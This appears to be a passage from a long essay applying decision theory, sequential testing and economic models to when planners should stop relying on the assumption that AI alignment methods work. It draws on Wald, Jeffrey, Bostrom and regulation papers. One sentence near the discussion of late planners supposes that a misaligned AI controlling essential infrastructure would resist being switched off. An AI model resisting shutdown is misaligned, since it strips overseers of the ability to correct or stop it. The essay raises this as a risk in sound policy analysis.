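Now suppose the planners have a 20 percent prior for H1 and think M is 50 times K. If no more evidence is coming, the threshold is 2 percent, and their prior is already ten times that before the first audit. By their own figures, they should never have adopted the assumption.

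Audits could help, but it would take thirty clean ones in a row to bring the probability of H1 below 2 percent. If each audit costs less than about 1 percent of K, the planners do better to start auditing than to reject the assumption outright. At a cost just under that limit, they should accept the assumption only when the probability of H1 falls to about 0.4 percent, which takes nearly fifty clean audits.

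Planners who still want to adopt the assumption have to show that one of the inputs is wrong. They might argue that M is smaller than it looks, because it counts only the harm that dropping the assumption would prevent, and that may be a small part of the total if other developers would go ahead anyway. But even if dropping the assumption prevented only a tenth of the harm, M would fall to 5K and the threshold would rise to 17 percent, still below the planners' prior. Adoption becomes reasonable only if dropping the assumption would prevent less than 8 percent of the harm.

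Others might argue that K is much larger. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, found an argument of this kind in Plato's *Meno*. Meno doubts that anyone can gain knowledge by inquiry, and Socrates replies that people will be better and braver if they think they ought to inquire. Jeffrey reads Socrates as granting that success may be improbable but thinking knowledge valuable enough to justify the attempt. With numbers Jeffrey chose for amusement, it was rational to inquire even if the chance of success was only one in a thousand.

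This is a good argument for doing alignment research on an optimistic assumption, because if the assumption is false, the main loss is wasted effort. It is a much weaker argument for deploying a powerful system on the same assumption, because a failure could do far more harm than wasting effort. The planners could accept the assumption for research and reject it for deployment, as Cohen's and Bratman's accounts of acceptance allow.

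Going ahead might also produce evidence that planners cannot get any other way. They would then be adopting the assumption partly as an experiment, and would have to account for the experiment's danger.

For planners who don't trust any prior, Wald proposed the minimax criterion, which selects the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. If M is greater than K, no more evidence is coming, and the only options are to keep or drop the assumption, a planner using minimax drops it however unlikely failure seems. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism, because it amounts to assuming that the probabilities are whichever ones would hurt the planner most. He granted that people would sometimes do well to be that cautious, but said that there was no account of when. The Possibility of catastrophe is an obvious candidate, but a rule that ignores how improbable the catastrophe is would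 also forbid many things that nobody wants to forbid.

### The burden of proof while the test is undecided

Calling the optimistic assumption H0 gives it no advantage in Wald's test. As *The sequential probability ratio test* points out, a planner can swap the two hypotheses, replace A with 1/B and B with 1/A, and get the same test. K, M and the prior can all favour one side, but the planner has to choose them deliberately. What planners do while the total is between the boundaries also matters a lot, because they can suspend judgement about alignment for years but must still choose each month whether to rely on the assumption.

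Suppose the audits in the example happen once a month. If the methods fail, planners who rely on the assumption until the test ends will rely on a false assumption for almost three years on average. If the methods work, planners who suspend reliance until the test ends will go without a true assumption for more than six years on average. Both groups can have the same alpha, beta and evidence.

Anthropic's 2023 rule is closer to suspending reliance on the optimistic assumption, and Amodei's 2026 statement is closer to continuing it. Planners who follow the rule and planners who follow the statement could agree on both boundaries and still disagree about what to do today.

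Drug regulators usually put the burden of proof on the developer. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models an approval process whose null hypothesis is that the drug falls short of the required standard. After each trial the regulator either approves the drug or asks for more evidence, and if the evidence is still insufficient when the process ends, the drug stays off the market. This protects patients from ineffective drugs, but developers bear the cost when the evidence is inconclusive and may abandon drugs that would have worked. In the model, the regulator addresses this by paying part of the trial costs. In simulations based on data about antibiotics, the benefit to society was more than 35 percent higher than with standard, non-sequential trials. A government that wanted AI developers to carry the burden of proof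 could likewise pay for some of the audits, which would be better than lowering the standard if it believed the standard was right.

Planners can change whether they rely on the assumption while the test is running. Let m be the monthly loss from relying on a false assumption, and k the monthly loss from going without a true one. If planners can switch freely, they should rely on the assumption in any month when the probability of H1 is below k/(k + m), which is the earlier formula with monthly losses. With m = 10k and a 20 percent prior, they would begin without the assumption and start relying on it provisionally after eleven clean audits, compared with the fifty-three they need to settle on it. The two outer cut-offs would also have to move, because the loss from waiting would differ between the two hypotheses.

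### Who should set the threshold

Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that should be the scientists who gather the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making this judgment. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required, before the first atomic bomb test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether they had consciously asked the question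 in that form.

One reply is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so scientists must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey disagreed because he thought scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities.

Jeffrey's main objection was that the harm done by wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is used. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify the use. If scientists accept or reject the statement once for everybody, they will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Even the strictest standard would be too strict for every less dangerous use. Jeffrey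 therefore wanted scientists to supply one probability and let each user apply their own losses. He admitted that this required a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, which did not exist, and that it bore little resemblance to ordinary science.

Jeffrey's objection applies directly to alignment. Suppose that either moving researchers to safety work or pausing development would prevent a loss of 50 if H1 is true. If H1 is false, moving the researchers causes a loss of 1 and pausing causes a loss of 10. Moving the researchers is then worthwhile once the probability of H1 reaches 2 percent, and pausing is worthwhile once it reaches 17 percent. A scientist who announces only that the optimistic assumption "still stands" hasn't told either decision-maker whether the probability of H1 has reached their threshold.

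Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defended a version of Rudner's conclusion against this objection. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run this risk well before they report a probability, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Policymakers never see most of those choices, so they cannot correct for them.

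Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined liver slides from female rats for tumours. Two later reviews of the same slides, one for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and one for the paper industry in 1990, produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so often that they settled classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their reassessment. Treating borderline slides as harmless risks too little regulation, and treating them as cancerous risks too much. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because they could have recognised the higher doses from the visible liver damage they caused.

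AI auditors would have to make similar judgements about what counts as serious misconduct. Suppose they count every borderline case, which raises the failure rate under H0 from 2 percent to 5 percent, but don't tell the planners. If the planners keep using the original likelihood ratios, they will drop a true assumption about 60 percent of the time instead of about 6 percent. The auditors' unreported choice affects alpha far more than the planners' choice of boundaries does.

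*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, describes a milder form of the problem. Conservative choices are one way to deal with uncertain figures, but evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Auditors and planners can also count the same worry twice. If the auditors lean towards alarm because a missed failure would be terrible, and the planners then use a large M for the same reason, the final decision will be more cautious than either group intended.

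Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the better starting point, because it lets the people who will bear the losses argue openly about K and M. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument but revives his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. For alignment audits, Douglas's objection suggests that auditors should report borderline cases separately and estimate how often each kind of result would occur under H0 and under H1. The planners could then calculate the likelihood ratios themselves, though they would still rely on the auditors to recognise which cases were borderline.

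## What dropping the assumption too early or too late would cost

So far K, the loss from dropping a true assumption, and M, the loss from keeping a false one, have been illustrative numbers. Estimates for AI vary enormously. The break-even risk of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is 97 percent in one estimate and 0.28 percent in another. Part of the gap comes from different ethical views, but a surprising amount comes from different assumptions about what AI would do for people and what a delay would achieve.

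### Bostrom's break-even risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, examined the harm that caution could do. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If it works, he supposes that everyone's risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

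(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

This is the K/(K + M) rule in units of life-years. Each person loses 1,360 years if the methods work but the AI is never launched (K), and 40 years if it is launched and the methods fail (M). K is 34 times M, whereas M was larger in most of the earlier examples. M is small here because the model includes only people now alive, who would all have died within a few decades anyway.

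The result also depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

### What waiting changes

Few people want to give up superintelligence for ever, and a delay costs far less. Bostrom therefore let the risk of failure fall each year as safety research progresses, while people go on dying at the usual rate. His assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

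(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s + d)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and d is a discount rate for people who care less about years further in the future. If s and d are both zero, the formula gives 97 percent again.

The delays in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting, and the last two columns from the formula.

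| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk is 20% now | If it is 50% now | If it is 80% now | Launch when the risk is down to | The same with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |

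Each year's fall is proportional to the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 20 percent down to 18 percent. That gain of two percentage points roughly equals the loss from waiting a year, since 2.5 percent of people die during the year and a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. Delays are longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to whether to pause. If the methods already work, a one-year pause loses about 34 life-years per person, so K is a fortieth of what it was. If they would have failed, M depends on the chance that the extra year fixes them. With a 10 percent chance, M is about 138 life-years, and the pause is worthwhile once the probability of failure reaches 20 percent. With a 50 percent chance, that threshold is under 5 percent. Even a planner who cares only about people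 now alive can have good reason to pause if the time would be well used.

Discounting strongly affects the choice between now and never, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. It has little effect when safety research is progressing quickly. Bostrom also tried models in which later years are worth less than earlier ones, or life after superintelligence is better than life now. These changed the delays but not the general pattern.

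Bostrom thought research would progress fastest just after the first sufficiently capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until such systems arrive in five years, then falls much faster in the first months afterwards. The best pause in that case begins when the systems arrive and lasts about nine months. He summed up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his account, pausing today would exhaust patience and lose lives at a time when each month of delay reduces the risk by less.

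### Whose losses count

Most objections to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concern its restriction to people now alive. Jan Kulveit commented that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the model leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only people now alive, but that doing so might be one component of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He had discussed people's concern for their children, and thought that younger people's concern for their parents would roughly balance it.

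Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that the choice of ethical framework had settled the answer in advance. He said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka granted that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from being indifferent to extinction.

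Haggstrom argued in *Full speed ahead!* that a heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but most of the people whom superintelligence might kill would have no say in building it. Haggstrom wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can analyse a trade-off without deciding who should make the choice. That is fair, but consent can't be converted into life-years, so a planner who thinks it necessary has to add a separate condition rather than just raise M.

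Bostrom has also said that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on his simplest model, which covers only average life expectancy. A commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical policy that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. The average is the same, but nearly everyone would find the policy monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people mind when good fortune is shared so unequally.

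Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the delay considerably. One commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to benefit those generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years, and their life expectancy was still about 1,000 years.

The usual argument for giving future people much more weight is that extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) values a one-year pause in science on this basis. A catastrophe that ends civilisation reduces all later welfare to zero, so a pause is valued for the whole future it protects. If this future is worth 14,000 life-years for each person now alive, the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97 percent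 to 9 percent, and larger values push it towards zero.

The threshold falls towards zero only if humanity would have an equally good future without superintelligence. If giving up superintelligence forever would forfeit a tenth of the future's value, K grows along with M, and the threshold can't fall below 10 percent however much the future is worth. So people who care above all about future generations still need to work out how much those generations would lose without superintelligence. Future generations would presumably lose very little from a short pause.

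The post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes whether adding up everyone's welfare supports delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* makes the more practical objection that only short-term effects are predictable enough to guide policy. Its writer is reluctant to impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for speculative benefits. This worry is reasonable for claims about the next billion years, but much weaker for extinction itself, because we can know that extinction would be permanent without a long-range forecast.

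The next table starts from Bostrom's simplest case and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Kind of disagreement | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | Fact | 33% |
| Ordinary medicine would give people 700 years anyway | Fact | 50% |
| Discount rate of 3% | Value | 44% |
| Failure is as bad for each person as losing 1,400 good years | Both | 49% |
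| Later generations count for 14,000 life-years per person alive | Value | 9% |
| The alternative is a one-year pause with a 10% chance of fixing methods that would fail | Fact | 20% |
| The same pause with a 50% chance | Fact | 5% |

The row about medicine reflects one commenter's complaint that Bostrom never estimated how likely long lives are without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or preserving bodies for later revival would justify waiting longer. The row about failure reflects another commenter's fear that a near miss could leave most people in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death.

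Values and facts can each change the threshold by a factor of ten or more, and their effects multiply. If the pause has a 10 percent chance of fixing the methods and later generations also count for 14,000 life-years, the threshold is about 2 percent.

### When the gain is wealth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. In the basic comparison, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year forever if AI never takes over the economy. If AI does take over, either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows faster, by 30 percent a year in the main example. The highest risk the planner would accept is one minus the ratio of welfare without a takeover to welfare after a takeover that people survive, which is again K/(K + M).

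The answer depends above all on θ, the planner's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. When θ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. If θ is 2, a year's welfare is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Someone consuming 100 times the minimum already has 99 percent of the maximum welfare, so unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 1 percent, while extinction would take away the 99 percent they have.

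The second column of the table gives the published results for a 3 percent discount rate. They all imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the survival minimum, a ratio that seems to come from dividing a year's consumption in dollars by a minimum of one dollar. The last column uses the same formulas with a more modest ratio of 100.

| θ | Tolerable risk, as published | If people consume 100 times the minimum |
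|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, as most studies of individual behaviour find, and therefore conclude that a planner should avoid such AI unless it is almost completely safe. The direction of the result seems sound, but the very small figures depend heavily on how far above bare survival they place the average person. They also caution that nobody knows whether the θ that describes individuals' choices should apply to humanity's attitude to its own extinction. That is partly an ethical question, so more data on people's savings won't settle it.

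When θ is high, the tolerable risk stays small even with fast growth. If θ is 1.5, raising the assumed growth rate from 5 to 40 percent a year moves the tolerable risk from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If θ is 1, the same change moves it from 9 to 53 percent.

Much of the difference from Bostrom's 97 percent comes from the benefits each model includes. In Bostrom's model, people gain centuries of life, while Growiec and Prettner's model includes only gains in consumption. Growiec and Prettner accept that the gamble would look better if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. So two planners could agree about extinction and risk aversion but still set very different thresholds because one expects AI to cure ageing.

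A planner can accept a large risk and still be willing to give up a lot to remove it. With θ at 1, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk of extinction if the only alternative were to do without the technology, but would also give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10 percent risk. A high threshold for dropping the optimistic assumption therefore does not justify spending little on alignment research.

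### Leads, false alarms and abandoned research

Dropping the assumption too early does other harm besides delaying benefits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that pauses for safety research and then resumes its original schedule. The figures are a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. At full speed, the developer has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One policy of learning first cuts this to 8 percent, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the policy's guarantees to hold. Under this policy, customers lose all the value of AI services for the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years.

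Gan doesn't convert lost services into risk. But giving up 13 percent of five years' services to cut the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be worse than losing a fifth of those services.

The model leaves out what a rival would do, except that it limits the delay to twelve months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival is less careful, dropping a true assumption could cause a catastrophe, because the rival could take the lead and not use the alignment methods that work.

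K then includes part of the catastrophe, so making the catastrophe worse no longer lowers the threshold much. Suppose that a careful developer's withdrawal raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the methods work, and lowers it by 20 points if they don't. If we ignore all other losses, the developer should withdraw once the probability of H1 reaches 2/(2 + 20), or 9 percent, however bad the catastrophe would be. Developers often cite careless rivals as a reason to continue, and they could make that argument much easier to check by estimating these two numbers.

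A false alarm can also make people less likely to act on later warnings. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may think it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. Warnings can lose credibility even without a pause, if nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world will need a later, equally serious warning, and that a false alarm now would halve the chance of people acting on that warning. The expected loss from the false alarm is then up to 5 percent of a catastrophe, which is enough to keep the threshold near 5 percent even if K includes no other losses.

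These numbers are invented, and the damage depends on how planners describe what they are doing. A developer who announces that disaster is imminent risks more credibility than one who announces a pause because the evidence has crossed a boundary published two years earlier. Planners can also move researchers or prepare a fallback without warning the public.

Bostrom also warned that, among other dangers, a pause could drive work into secret or military projects, become permanent, or let computing power accumulate and make progress more abrupt afterwards. Most of these dangers apply to government-imposed pauses. He thought it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he noted that current leads are only a few months.

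Dropping the assumption too early can also mean abandoning research that would have worked. G. Gordon Worley III's *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argued that researchers should accept this loss. He thought outcomes cluster near complete success and existential catastrophe, with little in between, so other things being equal, it is better to ignore an approach that would have succeeded than to pursue one that will unexpectedly fail. To reduce the risk of pursuing an approach that fails, he recommended relying on as few doubtful philosophical assumptions as possible.

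The argument is persuasive when several approaches are available, because rejecting a good one does little harm if another good one remains. It is less persuasive for the optimistic assumption as a whole. Someone who rejects every approach that might fail may have none left, and then K includes everything that aligned AI would have provided.

### What late planners can no longer do

The loss in the models is extinction, but M also depends on how much planners can still prevent when they change their minds, and this shrinks with time. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and expect competition to force reluctant companies to follow. Eventually people might be unable to run essential factories and computers without AI. A misaligned system with that much control would also resist being switched off. By then, planners could prevent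 very little by dropping the optimistic assumption.

Alternatives also take time to build. In the audit example, Wald's test takes almost three years on average to drop a false assumption. If an international agreement or a safer kind of AI would take another two years to prepare, planners who start only when the test ends will rely on a false assumption for almost five years. They would do better to start preparing at a much lower probability of H1. If the assumption turns out to be true, they will have wasted only the preparations.

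### How much evidence regulators should wait for

Governments face the same trade-off. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and some thirty countries back, called it the "evidence dilemma" in its first edition in January 2025 and again in 2026. AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their risks. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, and those that wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

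Some researchers and politicians have responded by asking for a high standard of evidence. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, he objected to rules that weren't based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues proposed that policymakers work out in advance which responses would suit which conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm. This is close to a stopping rule, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence for each condition must be.

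Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable, but argued that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues therefore wanted the first AI regulations to produce evidence, and their fifteen proposals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

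The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different regulations in mind. A duty to report incidents does little harm if AI turns out to be safe, so it takes much weaker evidence to justify than a ban on training larger models. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much reporting rules would burden developers and how much evidence would appear without them. The second question matters more, because a government could wait indefinitely for evidence that only developers can collect.

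## Optimal stopping when going ahead is itself risky

In Wald's test, each observation carries the same penalty whichever hypothesis is true. But the best evidence about advanced AI systems may come only from building them. If alignment methods fail, each step in building them could cause the disaster that the evidence was meant to prevent.

Suppose the planners in the audit example go ahead with development while they audit once a month, and each month of development has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if H1 is true. With the earlier boundaries, where alpha is 10 percent and beta is 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe before the test ends is about 26 percent under H1, and beta does not include this risk.

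In the Bellman equation, the cost of another observation changes from c to

c + p × h × M

where h is the chance of catastrophe per observation if the methods fail. The extra term grows with p. It hardly matters to planners who are nearly sure that the methods work, but it makes worried planners stop much sooner. Take the planners who had a 20 percent prior for H1 and an M of 50K. They did better to start auditing than to reject the assumption outright, as long as each audit cost less than about 1 percent of K. If h is 1 percent, another month of going ahead costs them 0.20 × 0.01 × 50K, or 10 percent of K, before they have paid the auditor. They should now drop the assumption at once, even if the audits are free.

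This applies only if the planners have to go ahead to get the evidence. If they can pause development and audit the models they already have, h is much smaller and the earlier analysis roughly holds.

### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied actions that can be postponed but not undone, such as building on a stretch of wilderness. They showed that planners who only compare expected benefits build too readily, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

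In a two-period example, a developer can go ahead with a powerful system now or wait for one period. If the alignment methods work, going ahead brings a benefit of 10 in each period. If they fail, it brings a loss of 30 in each period that nobody can undo. The probability of failure is 20 percent, so going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in the first period, compared with zero for waiting. Before the second period, safety researchers will find out whether the methods work.

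| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then go ahead only if the methods work | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting is better, although going ahead has the higher immediate expected value. A developer that waited but learned nothing would go ahead in the second period anyway and get 2. The researchers' finding is therefore worth 6 to a developer that has waited, and this is the option value of waiting. The finding is worth nothing to a developer that has already gone ahead, because that developer can no longer act on it.

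The result depends on both the irreversibility and the learning. If the developer could withdraw a failing system after one period, going ahead now would be worth 2 + 8 = 10 and would beat waiting. If the researchers were not going to learn anything, going ahead would be worth 4 and waiting only 2.

Waiting is better only if the evidence will be fairly good, though it need not be perfect. If the research never gives a false alarm, it needs more than a one-in-three chance of exposing failing methods. A single audit from the running example catches them only 10 percent of the time, so waiting for it is worth 2.44 and the developer should go ahead. The argument for waiting until we know more is strong only when someone is doing the research we would be waiting for.

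Delay can also be irreversible, which weakens or reverses the effect. The developer should go ahead now if there is more than a 50 percent chance that the opportunity will be gone by the second period. An 11 percent chance is enough if the danger is that a careless rival will take the lead and cause the loss of 30.

A pause can become permanent without anyone choosing that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water each time. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and after those decades, equally healthy successors will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he worries more about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion.

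### Learning by waiting

In the two-period example, the evidence arrives whether or not the developer goes ahead. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the same assumption in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If it does, some of the sectors using it will not be able to switch back, and the more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage will be.

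Nobody knows at the start whether the flaw exists. If it does, the chance of disaster is the same each year until it strikes. A year without disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety, much like a clean audit. In the paper's numerical example, the prior probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and the average wait for one, if it is coming, is 20 years. Each quiet year multiplies the odds of disaster by about 0.95. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40.

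A sector should switch when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster this year. The expected loss is the current chance of a disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back (50 percent in the example), times the value of what the sector would then lose. Sectors therefore switch in order of vulnerability, starting with the least vulnerable. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

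The table applies this rule to the example, in which the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sector switches after | Last sector switches after | Probability of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 years | 43 years | 2.8% |
| 3.8% | 9 years | 59 years | 1.3% |

The better technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy. Its benefits lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little, while the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. This holds only when the damage exceeds the technology's benefits. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

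Companies in the model switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government knows enough about each sector. A government that lacks this knowledge can still improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

These timescales shouldn't be read as advice about AI. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4 percent here, so it cannot represent the explosive growth that some people expect. It also treats harms as losses of output that the economy survives. Its most doubtful assumption for alignment is that a disaster can reveal itself in any year, however little anyone uses the technology, which makes every quiet year evidence of safety. If misalignment becomes dangerous only in systems far more capable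 than today's, quiet years before those systems exist are very weak evidence about them.

### Learning by proceeding

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption and got quite different advice. His model also has two periods, but the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything without adoption, and full adoption reveals the truth by the second period.

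His set-up fits the earlier numbers, with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 40, which makes a net loss of 30. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, for a planner who thinks the probability of harm is 20 percent and for one who thinks it is 27 percent. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile below 25 percent, so the first planner is an optimist and the second a pessimist. (The figures come from working through the model directly, because some of the formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips.)

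| How evidence arrives | Can adoption be undone? | Adopt now at 20% | Adopt now at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | 0% | 0% |
| By proceeding | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By proceeding | No | 67% | 45% |

When evidence comes only from adoption and adoption can be undone, even the pessimist should adopt fully, because finding out whether AI is harmful is worth risking a bad first period. With these numbers, full adoption remains the best choice up to a 40 percent probability of harm. When adoption cannot be undone, the optimist should keep AI out of a third of the economy, and the pessimist should try it in a little under half. In that case, nobody should adopt AI if the probability of harm is above about 29 percent.

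So two planners with otherwise the same beliefs and the same losses can reasonably want opposite policies if one thinks researchers can find the harm in a laboratory and the other thinks it will show up only in use. Gans thought researchers in laboratories were better at finding direct effects than effects that arise once many people change their behaviour in response. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but do harm at scale.

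Researchers can learn a lot about alignment without building stronger models, by studying the internal workings of current ones or by training small models to misbehave and trying to detect it. It is harder to learn this way whether the same methods hold for much more capable systems.

Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and learn from. If the harm is extinction, there is no second period in which to apply the lesson, so proceeding is useful for learning only if smaller failures come well before the disaster and people recognise them. His model doesn't include such warning signs.

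A compromise is to proceed on a small scale. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release a system directly or require it to start in a "sandbox", a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator either releases or withdraws it. This works if the trial is informative and the system can do little damage from inside it, but both conditions become harder to meet as systems become more capable.

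### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

These models mostly assume that the regulator knows how evidence arrives. In practice, the developer usually knows more than the regulator and bears less of the harm. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 40, society should stop once the probability of harm passes 25 percent. A developer that bears only half the harm would continue until that probability passed 50 percent.

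Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the regulation with the best worst-case outcome when the developer learns privately, and only by proceeding. They found that the regulator should leave the developer free up to a fixed level of development and then stop it, whatever the developer believes by then. The worst case involves what they call weak optimism, in which each stage that passes without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to justify the next stage to itself but not to society. Without a hard limit, society's expected loss in such cases can be arbitrarily large. If the regulator is also learning, the limit should change with the regulator's beliefs.

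*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to cases where one can learn both by proceeding and by waiting. In the model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and scaling it up cannot be reversed. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and is more willing to gamble because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

At each date, the regulator caps development at the level it would choose if it ran development itself with only the information it has. The developer may go more slowly but not faster, and the cap changes as the regulator learns. With the numbers above and evidence only from irreversible adoption, the first-period cap would be 100 percent of the economy if the regulator puts the probability of harm below 14 percent. The cap would be 67 percent at a probability of 20 percent, and zero above 29 percent.

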